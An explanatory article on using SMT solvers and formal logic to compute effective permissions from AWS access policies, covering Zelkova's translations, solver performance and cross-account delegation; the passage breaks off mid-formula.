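# Automated reasoning over cloud access policies: computing who can reach what

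## What is an effective permission, and why is it hard to compute?

Automated reasoning over cloud access policies uses mathematical logic to work out which identities can reach which resources in a cloud system, based on its written access rules, called access policies. Customers use a cloud provider's storage, databases and computing power by sending requests, such as to read a file, start a server or create a user. For each request, the provider's authorization engine gathers the policies that apply and allows or denies the request. Different people write these policies, often years apart, and attach them to different things, such as a user or the storage bucket that the user wants to read. The answer to a question like "who can read the payroll files?" may therefore not appear in any single policy, so someone has to compute it.

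Much of the published work on that computation concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose policy language has documented rules of evaluation.

### What a policy contains

An AWS policy is a text document made up of statements, each of which allows or denies something. The statement below, of the kind that an administrator attaches to a storage bucket, has all five main elements:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
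  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:user/ana"},
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::payroll/*",
  "Condition": {"IpAddress": {"aws:SourceIp": "11.22.33.0/24"}}
}
```

The effect is either Allow or Deny. The principal is the user, role, account or service that makes the request, here a user called Ana. The action is an operation of a particular service, here reading an object (a file) in S3, AWS's storage service. The resource is given as an Amazon Resource Name (ARN), a string that identifies it uniquely. The star stands for any run of characters, so the statement covers every object in the payroll bucket. The condition limits the statement to requests from the 256 IP addresses that begin with 11.22.33. A policy attached to Ana would omit the principal because, as AWS explains, it is implied to be the holder of the policy.

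The engine compares such statements with the request context, which is the information it receives about a request. AWS's *Processing the request context* lists the principal, the actions, the resources, data about the resource such as its tags, and data about the environment such as the IP address and the time of day, none of which includes Ana's purpose.

According to AWS (2025), the engine denies every request by default, except those from an account's root user, the identity that has full access to the account from the start. Any other request is allowed only if at least one statement allows it and no statement denies it. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, add that the order of the statements in a policy does not matter.

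A request can thus be denied in two ways, which AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* distinguishes. An implicit deny occurs when no statement allows the request, and an explicit deny occurs when a Deny statement matches it. Another policy can sometimes override an implicit deny, but nothing can override an explicit one.

AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* describes a user named Carlos whose policy allows him everything in a bucket named with his user name, but denies him every S3 action on resources that match the pattern `*log*`. When he tries to save a file to a different bucket, whose name ends in "-logs", AWS refuses because the Deny matches. He then saves the file to his own bucket successfully. Both results are presumably what the policy's author wanted. But the star matches any characters, including the slash between bucket name and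 file name, so the Deny also covers files in Carlos's own bucket whose names contain "log". He can save `notes.txt` there but not `catalog.txt`. This is easy to miss, partly because the documentation describes the statement as applying to bucket names.

### Grants and caps

Every identity and resource belongs to an account, and companies often hold many accounts. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (Yi, 2024) recommends a separate account for each product or environment, so that a mistake or breach in one does not spread to the rest. An organization joins accounts into a tree, whose branches AWS calls organizational units, and lets a central team set policies for all of them. A role is an identity with its own permissions that people, programs or services can take on temporarily, through a session whose credentials expire. A role is also a resource, and its "trust policy" determines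 who may take it on.

Six kinds of policy matter most for what follows. Some grant access and others only cap it.

| Policy | Attached to | Grants or caps |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-based policy | A user, a group of users or a role | Grants |
| Resource-based policy | A resource, such as a bucket, a secret or a role | Grants |
| Service control policy (SCP) | An organization, a branch of it or an account | Caps what users and roles in those accounts can do |
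| Resource control policy (RCP) | An organization, a branch of it or an account | Caps what anyone can do to resources in those accounts |
| Permissions boundary | A user or a role | Caps what identity-based policies can grant |
| Session policy | A session, at the moment it begins | Caps what the session takes over from the user or role behind it |

Any of the six can also contain an explicit deny. An Allow, however, has a different effect in a grant than in a cap. An SCP that allows all of S3 lets other policies grant access to S3 but grants none itself.

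AWS counts nine policy types. The other three are endpoint policies, which restrict traffic through a particular private network connection, and two more ways to grant access to other accounts: access control lists, which have their own syntax, and shares made through the Resource Access Manager service. Caps have also become harder to read since September 2025, when AWS (2025) extended the full policy language to SCPs, including conditions and individual resources in Allow statements. A cap can now be as complex as the grants it limits.

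### The policies taken together

An effective permission is an access that the engine allows once it has evaluated all applicable policies together. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the combination in terms of sets: within one account, the grants of identity-based and resource-based policies add up (a union), and caps cut the result down (an intersection). For a user and a resource in the same account, where the resource's policy names that user directly, the documented rules come to this:

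> allowed = no explicit deny AND SCPs AND RCPs AND (resource-based policy OR (identity-based policy AND permissions boundary))

Each policy in the expression counts as true if it contains an Allow that matches the request, and a cap that nobody has set also counts as true. The permissions boundary is inside the brackets with the identity-based policy, so it does not limit the resource-based policy, which people tend to find counterintuitive.

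AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* illustrates the effect with a user named Shirley. Her boundary allows S3 and two other services, while her only identity-based policy allows her to create users in IAM, AWS's service for identities and permissions. She can do nothing, because no action is allowed by both documents. Someone who reads only the boundary might wrongly conclude that she can use S3, and someone who reads only the policy might think she can create users.

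The other example has the opposite result. Nikhil's identity-based policies cover IAM and read access to S3, and his boundary allows a handful of services. None of these documents mentions Secrets Manager, the AWS service that stores passwords and keys. But if the policy on a particular secret names Nikhil and allows him to read it, he can. The missing Allow for Secrets Manager in his boundary is only an implicit deny, which does not limit what a resource's own policy grants to a user by name. The boundary does contain an explicit Deny for a bucket of logs, so he could not read the logs even if the bucket's policy allowed it. An auditor who read only the documents attached to Nikhil would correctly conclude that he can't read the logs, but would miss his access to the secret.

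The expression also doesn't hold for every principal. If the secret's policy named a role instead of a user, AWS would apply the role's boundary and any session policy to that grant too. If it named one particular session of the role, neither would limit the grant. These two versions of the policy would differ by only a few characters in the Principal element. For encryption keys and for assuming a role, the resource's own policy must supply an Allow, whatever the identity-based policy contains. When the principal and the resource belong to different accounts, both accounts' policies must allow the access. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) observe in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* that earlier formal work had mostly treated policies one at a time, while real engines combine several types that interact in different ways.

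The person asking may also be unable to see all the policy documents. AWS notes that a member of an organization may have to ask the organization's administrator whether an SCP or RCP blocks a request.

### Too many requests to try

Even with every relevant policy gathered, a computer can't feasibly check every possible request to see which ones the engine would allow. It could easily get through AWS's more than 20,000 distinct actions, but requests can also contain free-form text and numbers, which have too many possible values to check one by one.

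There are too many possible requests to check one by one. Even for one principal reading objects from one bucket, there are about 141 trillion possible object names made of ten lowercase letters. If a policy has a condition on the source address, each name must be checked with each of the 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older internet standard, which gives roughly 6 × 10²³ requests. At a billion checks a second, this would take about 19 million years, without covering capital letters, longer names, tags, dates or other users. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, a paper on one of AWS's analyzers, calls this a "combinatorial blowup" and lists user names, accounts, hostnames and IP addresses among its causes. Backes and colleagues also report that people who tried to enumerate requests soon found the task intractable.

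Testing only a sample of requests can still miss important cases. Carlos could save a thousand files to his bucket before saving one with "log" in its name, and a policy may expose data only for one odd combination of values that no tester would think to try.

### Patterns, simulations and proofs

One approach is to search the policy text for suspicious patterns instead of reasoning about requests. For example, a star in the Principal element can open a resource to everybody. Backes and colleagues report that some AWS users had written such checks, which are quick and catch common mistakes. But a check for stars can raise a false alarm, because a star is harmless if a condition limits the statement to the company's own private network. It can also miss real exposure. In an example from AWS, an author tries to keep one principal out of a bucket by writing an Allow for everyone except that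 principal. This opens the bucket to almost the whole world, and a check that looks only for a star doesn't detect it.

A simulator avoids this weakness because it applies the actual evaluation rules, though to one request at a time. AWS offers one, described in its *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*. The user picks an identity or pastes in some policies, picks actions and resources, and gets back "allowed" or "denied" for each. The user must also supply most of the values that conditions depend on, and these can change the result. In an example from AWS's *simulate-custom-policy*, the manual page for the command-line version, a policy allows database operations after a certain moment in August 2018. The simulator correctly returns "allowed" for a date in April 2019 and an implicit deny for a date in April 2014. The command doesn't accept wildcards in action names, so testing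 every S3 operation requires listing them all.

Classmethod's *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features* reports that the simulator gained cross-account simulation on July 30, 2026. The simulator still does not cover RCPs, and AWS advises users to check its results against the live environment. A separate AWS operation avoids invented inputs by looking up a real request. Given the identifier from an "access denied" message, it returns the request context and the policies that the engine evaluated, for at least 24 hours after the refusal. This helps explain why a program has stopped working, but not whether a request that nobody has made yet would be allowed.

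The remaining approach is to leave the request unknown. In algebra one can show that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1 without trying any values of x, and policies can be analyzed the same way. A program translates the policies into a logical formula whose variables are the principal, the action, the resource and the values that conditions refer to. The formula is true exactly for the requests that the policies allow. AWS's internal tool Zelkova works this way. To find out whether anybody outside the company can read a bucket, the program checks whether any values make the formula true when the principal is an outsider, the action is a read and the resource is that bucket.

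### Solvers and soundness

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that answers questions of that form. Given a formula over strings, numbers and bits, it either finds values that make the formula true, in which case the formula is satisfiable, or proves that there are none. The theories are the rules for particular kinds of data, such as arithmetic for numbers. One part of the solver selects which of the formula's elementary conditions to treat as true, and specialised procedures check whether those conditions can hold together.

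AWS illustrates this with the claim that x + y > x − y. To test a claim, a solver looks for values that break it, and here it soon finds some, such as x = 5 and y = −1. If the claim covers only positive values of y, values that break it must satisfy both y > 0 and x + y ≤ x − y. The second condition simplifies to y ≤ 0, which contradicts the first. The solver has therefore proved the claim for infinitely many values without trying any of them.

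The same method works on Carlos's policy. We can use it to check whether there is a file in his own bucket that he cannot save. The variable r stands for the resource in a request, and "carlos" is short for the name of his bucket.

> r starts with "carlos/" AND r contains "log"

The formula is satisfiable, and a solver can return "carlos/log" as a witness, a concrete request that demonstrates the problem. Can he ever save anything to a resource with "log" in its name? Any request that his policies allow must escape the Deny, so the formula would have to include both of these:

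> r contains "log" AND NOT (r contains "log")

No string satisfies that condition. The solver's negative answer covers every request that the enumeration above would have taken millions of years to check.

An analysis is sound if, whenever it reports "no access", no request in its model is allowed. Backes and colleagues point out that pattern checks are unsound in this sense because they do not take full account of what a policy means. Soundness alone is not enough, since a tool that reported every resource as open to everyone would be sound but useless. The complementary property is completeness, which rules out false alarms. AWS, describing an analyzer for Cedar, a separate policy language, defines completeness as the guarantee that a reported violation corresponds to at least one scenario that can occur.

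The analyzer's answers are guaranteed only within its model, so it matters which policies the model omits. An analyzer that ignores RCPs may report access that an RCP would have blocked, but its "no access" answers still hold, since omitting a cap can only make the computed permissions too wide. Omitting a grant is more serious, because the analyzer can then miss real access. If it worked only from the documents attached to Nikhil, it could reason correctly and still wrongly conclude that he can't read the secret when a policy attached elsewhere lets him.

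## How does a solver check every possible request against one policy?

Zelkova checks one policy at a time. It translates that policy, and a second policy that expresses a security requirement, into formulas and has solvers compare the two. Backes and colleagues described this design in 2018, and Barnett and colleagues use it as the building block of a newer tool that combines several policies.

### From a policy to a formula

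The main variables in the formula are the principal p, the action a and the resource r of an unknown request. Each statement in the policy becomes a condition on them:

> statement = (p is a listed principal) AND (a is a listed action) AND (r is a listed resource) AND (all conditions hold)

The first three brackets are chains of ORs, with one comparison for each listed value. A statement that lists two users and two files therefore covers all four user-file pairs. An administrator who wants Ana to read only the payroll and Ben to read only the invoices must write two statements.

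The statements then combine according to their effect:

> policy = (at least one Allow statement matches) AND NOT (at least one Deny statement matches)

The first bracket accounts for implicit denies and the second for explicit ones.

The formula is also about as long as the policy. A condition on the source address makes enumeration much harder, but it adds only one comparison to the formula.

### Two policies for an exam

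Backes and colleagues demonstrate the comparison with two policies, X and Y, for a bucket where a university course, CS240, keeps an exam and its answers. For simplicity, all students share one identity, and so do all teaching assistants ("tas"). The action getObject means reading a file.

| Policy | Effect | Principal | Action | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Allow | students | getObject | cs240/Exam.pdf |
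| X | Allow | tas | getObject | cs240/Exam.pdf, cs240/Answer.pdf |
| Y | Allow | * | getObject | cs240/* |
| Y | Deny | students | getObject | cs240/Answer.pdf |

Policy X lists who may read which file. Policy Y opens the whole bucket for reading and then withholds the answers from students. At a glance, either might seem to do the job. Their translations are:

```text
X0 = (a = "getObject") AND (p = "students") AND (r = "cs240/Exam.pdf")
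X1 = (a = "getObject") AND (p = "tas")
     AND (r = "cs240/Exam.pdf" OR r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")
X  = X0 OR X1

Y0 = (a = "getObject") AND (r starts with "cs240/")
Y1 = (a = "getObject") AND (p = "students") AND (r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")
Y  = Y0 AND NOT Y1
```

Y0 has no condition on p because the star matches every principal.

To check whether Y allows everything that X allows, the solver searches for a counterexample, a request that makes X true and Y false. Y is false if Y0 is false or Y1 is true. Y0 can't be false, because X allows only getObject requests for files whose names start with "cs240/". Y1 would therefore have to be true, which means that a student is reading the answers. But X0 requires r to be the exam, and X1 requires p to be a teaching assistant, so neither allows that request. There is no counterexample, so X implies Y.

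The search in the other direction succeeds. If a student reads `cs240/ClassRoster.pdf`, Y is true and X is false. The same is true if a stranger reads `cs240/Answer.pdf`, because the Deny in Y applies only to students. The star in Y also covers people who haven't signed in, so a student could presumably get the answers by signing out first.

### Requirements written as policies

One policy is "less-or-equally-permissive" than another, in the paper's term, if the second allows every request that the first allows. Checking this in both directions gives four possible results for a pair of policies A and B:

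| Does A allow a request that B doesn't? | Does B allow a request that A doesn't? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| No | Yes | A is less permissive |
| Yes | No | A is more permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something that it can't translate.

To check a security requirement this way, somebody has to write the requirement as a policy. Suppose the university wants people to read its files only from its own virtual private cloud (VPC), an isolated network inside AWS, whose identifier is vpc-111bbb222. The administrator writes a policy B with two Allow statements:

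> B1: anyone may use getObject on any resource, if the request comes from vpc-111bbb222
>
> B2: anyone may use any other action on any resource

B serves only as an upper bound, and attaching it to a bucket would be dangerous. Zelkova checks whether the bucket's real policy allows only requests that B also allows. If the real policy allows a request that B doesn't, that request must be a getObject from outside the VPC, because B2 covers all other actions and B1 covers requests from inside. Any counterexample therefore violates the requirement. B2 is needed because the requirement concerns only reading, and without B2 a policy that let someone upload a file would also fail the check.

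Policy Y fails this check because a stranger can read the files from anywhere. It passes if the administrator adds the VPC condition to its Allow statement.

A requirement can also set a minimum, in which case Zelkova checks whether the requirement implies the policy. Y passes if X describes the access that the course needs, because Y provides all of that access, but it fails if X describes the most access allowed for the course. For example, when a customer signs up for Amazon GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, Zelkova checks that the customer's policy includes the permissions that the service needs.

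Writing requirements in the policy language spares administrators from learning a second, more mathematical one, but it limits what they can require. A policy describes a set of individual requests, so it can't express a rule such as "nobody may both submit and approve a payment", which concerns two requests by the same person. In 2018, Zelkova also returned only the result of the comparison, or a true or false answer for a built-in check such as whether a policy opens a resource to the public. Backes and colleagues left showing users the solver's counterexample to future work.

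### Translating wildcards

Most of the formula concerns strings, because AWS identifies principals, actions and resources by strings. A value without wildcards becomes a simple equation. For a pattern with one or two stars, Zelkova uses the operations "starts with", "ends with" and "contains". The formulas for Carlos's bucket in the previous section had this form. Patterns that these operations can't express become regular expressions, a more general notation in which a dot stands for any single character and a dot followed by a star stands for any run of characters.

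| Pattern in the policy | Translation |
|---|---|
| `cs2*/Exam*` | starts with "cs2" AND contains "/Exam" |
| `*240/*Exam` | contains "240/" AND ends with "Exam" |
| `ab*bc` | starts with "ab" AND ends with "bc" AND is not "abc" |
| `cs???/Exam*` | matches the regular expression `cs.../Exam.*` |

The pattern `ab*bc` needs the extra clause because "abc" starts with "ab" and ends with "bc" but uses the same b for both. The pattern requires two b's, so the shortest string it matches is "abbc".

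The simple operations don't check the order of the middle parts when a pattern has more than two stars. For `a*b*c*d`, they would require a string that starts with "a", contains "b", contains "c" and ends with "d". The string "acbd" meets all four conditions but doesn't match the pattern, which needs a "b" before a "c". In an Allow statement of the policy under test, this mistake would make the policy look more permissive than it is and could cause a false alarm. In a Deny statement, the mistake would be worse because the formula would treat a request for "acbd" as blocked when AWS might allow it, making the analysis unsound. Zelkova therefore uses regular expressions for patterns with more than two stars, and for every pattern with a question mark, the wildcard for exactly one character.

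Capital letters cause a similar problem, since some condition operators ignore case and others don't. If all the comparisons on a key ignore case, Zelkova converts their values to lower case. If only some do, converting the values would make the case-sensitive comparisons wrong, so Zelkova instead writes the case-insensitive ones as regular expressions that accept both forms of each letter, such as `[uU][pP]` for "up".

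### Ranges of addresses

An IPv4 address is a string of 32 bits, which people write as four numbers from 0 to 255. In the range 11.22.33.0/24, the "/24" means that only the first 24 bits matter. Zelkova represents the address as a bit vector, a fixed-length row of bits, and sets the irrelevant bits to zero before comparing. In hexadecimal notation, where every two digits stand for one of the four numbers, the tests for this range and for the wider range 11.22.0.0/16 are:

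```text
C0: (ip & FFFFFF00) = 0B162100        11.22.33.0/24
C1: (ip & FFFF0000) = 0B160000        11.22.0.0/16
```

The & operator keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers, so applying it with FFFFFF00 keeps the first 24 bits of the address and sets the last eight to 0.

The statement in the previous section lets Ana read the payroll files only from 11.22.33.0/24. If her company requires all reads to come from 11.22.0.0/16, the solver looks for an address that satisfies the statement's condition (C0) but not the company's (C1). No such address exists, because C0 fixes the first 24 bits of the address, and the first 16 of those match the 16 bits that C1 requires. The reverse check does find an address, since 11.22.44.5 satisfies C1 but not C0.

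### When the request lacks a value

Some requests lack the value that a condition refers to. A request from the open internet, for example, has no VPC. Zelkova therefore uses two variables for each condition key. One represents whether the key is present in the request context, and the other represents its value.

Suppose that a statement lets anyone list the contents of the payroll bucket from vpc-111bbb222, provided that they ask only for names that start with "2026/". S3 calls the requested beginning of the name a prefix. The statement becomes:

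```text
(a = "listBucket") AND (r = "payroll")
AND vpcExists AND (vpc = "vpc-111bbb222")
AND prefixExists AND (prefix starts with "2026/")
```

If Ana sends a request from that network with the prefix "2026/march/", every line is true. If her request has no prefix, prefixExists is false and the statement doesn't match. A policy can list several values for one key, which Zelkova joins with OR, but separate conditions must all hold.

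The policy language also has a suffix, IfExists, that makes a condition apply only when the key is present. With this suffix, the VPC condition becomes:

> vpcExists IMPLIES (vpc = "vpc-111bbb222")

An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A request from another VPC therefore fails, but a request from the open internet passes because vpcExists is false. The policy's author may have meant to admit only the company's private network, but the IfExists suffix also lets anyone who isn't on a private network list the bucket's contents.

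Backes and colleagues give an example that is harder to spot. Amazon SQS is a service that holds messages in a queue until a program collects them. Two policies allow anyone to send messages to a queue, on the condition that the message comes from a source called "mytopic". The first policy uses the operator ArnEquals, which compares resource names, and the second uses ForAllValues:ArnEquals. The longer name may sound stricter, since it seems to require every value to be right. But a claim about all the values of a key is true when there are no values, in the same way that "all my yachts are insured" is true of someone who has no yachts. The two conditions are:

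```text
ArnEquals:               sourceExists AND (source = "mytopic")
ForAllValues:ArnEquals:  sourceExists IMPLIES (source = "mytopic")
```

Under the second policy, a message sent without a source in the request context satisfies the condition, so the queue is open to anyone. Zelkova's built-in check for SQS correctly reports the second policy as open and the first as not open. A search of the policy text could easily miss the difference, because both policies have a star for the principal and a condition that names one particular source.

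### How hard the problem can get

According to Backes and colleagues, wildcards make comparing policies PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, though it may take exponentially long. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class and at least as hard as NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether a route through many cities can stay within a given distance. Nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case of a PSPACE-complete problem.

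Even a short pattern can be hard to analyze. The pattern `*a` followed by 20 question marks matches any string whose 21st character from the end is an "a". A program that reads a string from left to right must keep track of which of the last 21 characters were an "a", because the string could end at any point. That record takes 21 bits, which can be in about 2.1 million different states, and a program that computes which strings are possible may have to consider all of them. A policy can contain many patterns, and a counterexample has to match some of them while avoiding others, so in the worst case the numbers of states for the different patterns multiply together.

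Backes and colleagues argue that considering only strings up to a certain length makes an analysis unsound, because the only request that reveals a problem may lie beyond that limit. An earlier tool for XACML, a policy language that isn't specific to one provider, limited its search in this general way.

Real policies are usually much easier than the worst case. The policy language has no loops or arithmetic, and its conditions can't refer to the length of a string. Numbers appear only in comparisons, such as whether one value is greater than another. Many resource patterns are just a fixed path followed by a star, so the solver only has to check whether a string starts with that path. Barnett and colleagues add that Zelkova simplifies formulas before solving them. For example, if a pattern is only a star, Zelkova omits the comparison because every string would match.

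### Several solvers at once

In 2018, Zelkova sent each formula to three solvers in parallel and used the first answer that came back. Microsoft's Z3 and the academic solver CVC4 were general-purpose. AWS built the third, Z3automata, as an extension of Z3 for regular expressions.

The general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4, failed on some problems that are easy for a person. Backes and colleagues report that neither could determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No such string exists, because any string that matches the first pattern starts with "a" and later contains the three b's that the second pattern needs, and the second pattern's first star can match the additional b. Z3 and CVC4 are designed for a more general problem, solving equations between strings with unknown parts, which sometimes makes them slow on pure pattern matching. A small change in how Zelkova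 wrote a formula could also turn a problem that they solved quickly into one that they never finished.

Z3automata uses a standard method that always finishes in principle. It converts each regular expression into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one character at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The automaton matches the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. There is a standard way to combine two automata into one that accepts exactly the strings that match one pattern and not the other. If a path leads to an accepting state in the combined automaton, the characters along it form an example of such a string, and if there is no path, no such string exists. However, the automata can become enormous, as with the pattern with 20 question marks.

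To see which solver was most useful, Backes and colleagues took a random million checks in which the formula was satisfiable and another million in which it wasn't. They counted how often each solver answered first:

| Type of formula | Z3 | CVC4 | Z3automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | 965,092 | 34,908 | 0 |
| Satisfiable | 959,543 | 39,932 | 525 |

Z3 was fastest about 96% of the time. Z3automata was never fastest on an unsatisfiable formula because, according to the paper, a contradiction among the simple string conditions always settled those cases. For example, if p must be both "students" and "tas", a solver can ignore any complicated pattern elsewhere in the formula. To show that a formula is satisfiable, a solver has to find values that meet all the conditions, including the complicated ones.

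Z3 and CVC4 often never finished on the 525 cases, so without Z3automata many of them would have ended in "unknown". Such cases make up only about one in 1,900 satisfiable formulas, but they could still come up thousands of times a day, because AWS services were already making between a few million and tens of millions of daily calls to Zelkova. The table covers only formulas with a known answer, so it doesn't show how often all three solvers failed.

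On a separate sample of a million policy questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies, translate them and return the result. This was fast enough for a web page that shows whether a bucket is public, but at that rate 100,000 of every ten million questions would take longer.

### Growth and newer solvers

By 2022, AWS was generating a billion SMT queries a day, up from about a thousand five years earlier, which means that much rarer failures now matter. The billion isn't directly comparable with the tens of millions of daily calls in 2018, because one call to an analyzer can lead to many solver queries.

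This makes it difficult to upgrade the solvers. AWS wanted to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, and tested both on about 15,000 of Zelkova's slower queries with a limit of 30 seconds. cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 couldn't finish in time, but timed out on others that CVC4 could solve. Even after a fix to cvc5, CVC4 was about twice as fast on many of the easier queries. In another test, AWS shuffled the parts of each formula and renamed its variables, which doesn't change the meaning, and cvc5 then failed to finish several queries in time. Customers whose policies haven't changed would not expect a software update to break their analysis. AWS eventually added cvc5 but kept CVC4.

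Barnett and colleagues list four solvers in 2025: Z3, CVC4, cvc5 and NFA2SAT. Z3automata is no longer on the list. NFA2SAT also specialises in regular expressions, but it translates the whole problem into true-or-false variables and passes it to a SAT solver, which handles only such variables. Lotz, Kulczynski and Nowotka (2025) describe the method in *S2S* and adapt it for their own solver. In this method, the solver first looks for solutions made of short strings. If there are none, it raises the limits on length and tries again.

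This resembles the shortcut that Backes and colleagues rejected as unsound, but NFA2SAT also calculates a maximum length for the strings in a shortest solution. If the limits reach that length and the solver still finds no solution, none exists. According to Lotz and colleagues, the solver can always calculate this length for formulas with no integer conditions and no equations that join strings. Zelkova's string conditions don't join strings, so they belong to this group.

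NFA2SAT also reduces the number of characters it has to consider. The standard format for string problems has an alphabet of 196,608 characters, but a policy may mention only a few dozen. The rest all match the policy's patterns in the same way, so one extra character per variable can represent them. *Solving String Constraints with Concatenation Using SAT* (Lotz, Goel and colleagues, 2024) extended NFA2SAT to formulas that join strings together. Four of its six authors worked at AWS.

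Other researchers have also improved string solvers considerably since 2018. *OSTRICH2* (2025), which introduces one such solver, lists the analysis of AWS policies among the field's successes and names about ten solvers that support a common format for string problems. In the 2024 SMT-COMP, an annual solver competition, Z3-Noodler solved 32,195 of 32,659 string problems and cvc5 solved 30,457 (*QF_Strings (Single Query Track)*, 2024).

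Z3-Noodler is nevertheless not among the four solvers that Barnett and colleagues list. They don't explain why, but a solver that wins a competition may still be slow on some queries that AWS's present solvers can handle. The competition also allows 20 minutes per problem, while AWS customers need each check to finish within 3 seconds, according to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024).

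No single solver is best at everything. Lotz and colleagues compared five on pure string problems, with a limit of 20 seconds per problem, counting only problems that S2S supports. Z3-Noodler solved the most, 18,889, in 1,507 seconds, not counting the attempts that ran out of time. S2S solved 107 fewer but took less than half as long, 695 seconds. Z3, the fastest of Zelkova's solvers on 96% of checks in 2018, solved 18,663 and took 3,763 seconds.

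## How are policies from several accounts combined into one answer?

When a company shares a storage bucket with a supplier, at least two policies determine whether the supplier's programs can read it, and each company writes only its own. Zelkova's formula covers a single policy. IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, which Barnett and colleagues built at AWS, uses Zelkova to translate each policy and adds a model of how the authorization engine combines the results.

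### Ace and the Photo bucket

Their main example concerns a role named Ace in account 111, which requests an object from a bucket named Photo in account 222. (Real account numbers have twelve digits.) They write the role's full name as 111/Ace. The decision depends on two policies:

| Case | Policy attached to Ace | Policy attached to Photo | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Lets account 111 read objects | Deny |
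| B | Lets Ace read objects in Photo | None | Deny |
| C | Lets Ace read objects in Photo | Lets account 111 read objects | Allow |

In case A, the bucket's owner has opened it to account 111, but nobody in that account has given Ace permission to use it. In case B, an administrator of account 111 has given Ace permission to read someone else's bucket, but the bucket's owner hasn't agreed. Both sides have agreed only in case C.

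The obvious approach is to run Zelkova on each policy separately and combine the two answers. For Ace's policy, the answer is no in case A and yes in cases B and C. For the bucket's policy, it is no in all three cases. Case B has no bucket policy at all. In cases A and C, the bucket's policy translates to:

> p = "111" AND a = "s3:GetObject"

The principal in the request is "111/Ace", which is a different string from "111", so the formula is false.

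Cases B and C therefore produce the same two answers, yes for Ace's policy and no for the bucket's, although AWS denies the request in B and allows it in C. Any rule that uses only these answers, whether it combines them with AND, OR or something else, must return the same result for both cases. A rule that requires both policies to allow the request is unsound because it reports no access in case C, while one that requires only Ace's policy to allow it raises a false alarm in case B.

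Zelkova also returns "no" for both implicit and explicit denies, although another policy can sometimes override an implicit deny but never an explicit one. A model of the engine therefore needs three outcomes for each policy: allow, implicit deny and explicit deny.

### Trusting an account

Case C works because of delegation. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* calls the account that holds the resource (here 222) the trusting account, and the account that holds the principal (here 111) the trusted account. The bucket's owner gives access to account 111 as a whole, and that account's administrators pass it on to the roles and users they choose. The owner doesn't need to know which roles exist in account 111 or update the bucket's policy when they change.

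Barnett and colleagues stress that a principal can pass on only the access it has. If the bucket's policy lets account 111 only read objects, no policy in account 111 can let Ace delete them.

The same limit applies when the owner names a role directly. In AWS's example, Carlos has a role called Demo in one account and wants to use a bucket in another. Demo's policy allows every S3 action with "Object" in its name, including deleting objects. The bucket's policy names Demo but allows it only to read, write, replicate and restore objects. Carlos can therefore save a file to the bucket but can't delete one, even though Demo's policy allows deletion.

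Dahan (2022), in *Diving Deeply into IAM Policy Evaluation*, a write-up of a talk by two AWS engineers, compares three ways to share a resource with another account:

| What the resource's policy contains | If the other account deletes the role and creates it again | Who can gain access |
|---|---|---|
| The account | Access continues | Any identity that the account's administrators choose |
| The role | Access stops | That role only |
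| The account, with a condition on the role's name | Access continues | Any role with that name |

Access stops in the second row because AWS stores a unique identifier for the role, and a new role gets a new identifier even if it has the same name. The condition in the third row compares names, so it still matches. But someone in account 111 who can create roles could create a new one called Ace after the original is gone.

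When the bucket's policy delegates access to account 111, someone who can read only that policy knows that identities in the account might have access, but can't tell which ones do. To find out, an analyzer also needs the policies from account 111.

All of this delegation takes place within a single request. If Ace took on another role and used its permissions, the model would evaluate that as a separate request from a different principal.

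### Evaluating the same policy twice

The engine's code is secret, but Barnett and colleagues published a simplified version of the part that handles this example. It evaluates Ace's policy once and the bucket's policy twice:

```text
trusted   = Ace's policy, for a request by 111/Ace
trusting  = Photo's policy, for a request by 111/Ace
delegated = Photo's policy, for a request by 111
```

If any of the three outcomes is an explicit deny, the engine refuses the request. Otherwise it applies this rule:

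> allowed = (trusted = allow) AND (trusting = allow OR delegated = allow)

The additional evaluation separates case B from case C:

| Case | trusted | trusting | delegated | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Implicit deny | Implicit deny | Allow | Deny |
| B | Allow | Implicit deny | Implicit deny | Deny |
| C | Allow | Implicit deny | Allow | Allow |

The check for explicit denies also covers both evaluations of the bucket's policy, so a Deny statement that names account 111 blocks Ace, even though the strings "111" and "111/Ace" don't match.

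To turn such rules into formulas, Barnett and colleagues designed a small special-purpose language. They decided against translating the engine's Java code directly. The engine handles about a billion requests a second, and its code is written for speed, so the resulting formulas would have been hard for both people and solvers to work with. AWS's documentation is easier to read but too far from the code for a line-by-line comparison. A program in the new language follows the order of the engine's steps and leaves the details of each policy to Zelkova. For case C, it amounts to this:

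```text
AllowI         = (the principal is 111/Ace)
                 AND (Ace's policy allows {111/Ace, a, r})
AllowR         = (Photo's policy allows {111/Ace, a, r})
AllowDelegateR = (the principal is a role or a user)
                 AND (Photo's policy allows {111, a, r})

result         = AllowI AND (AllowR OR AllowDelegateR)
```

The braces hold the principal, action and resource for each evaluation. Neither policy in case C contains a Deny, so this excerpt includes no check for one.

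The test for a role or a user is needed because different kinds of principal receive access by different routes. Dahan notes that, strictly speaking, requests come from a session of a role, never from the role itself. This adds a step, because the account passes access to the role, which then passes it to the session. The full model covers these longer chains, but the example omits them for simplicity.

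The tool then replaces each evaluation with Zelkova's formula for that policy and principal. The result for case C is:

```text
( "111/Ace" = "111/Ace"
  AND a = "s3:GetObject"
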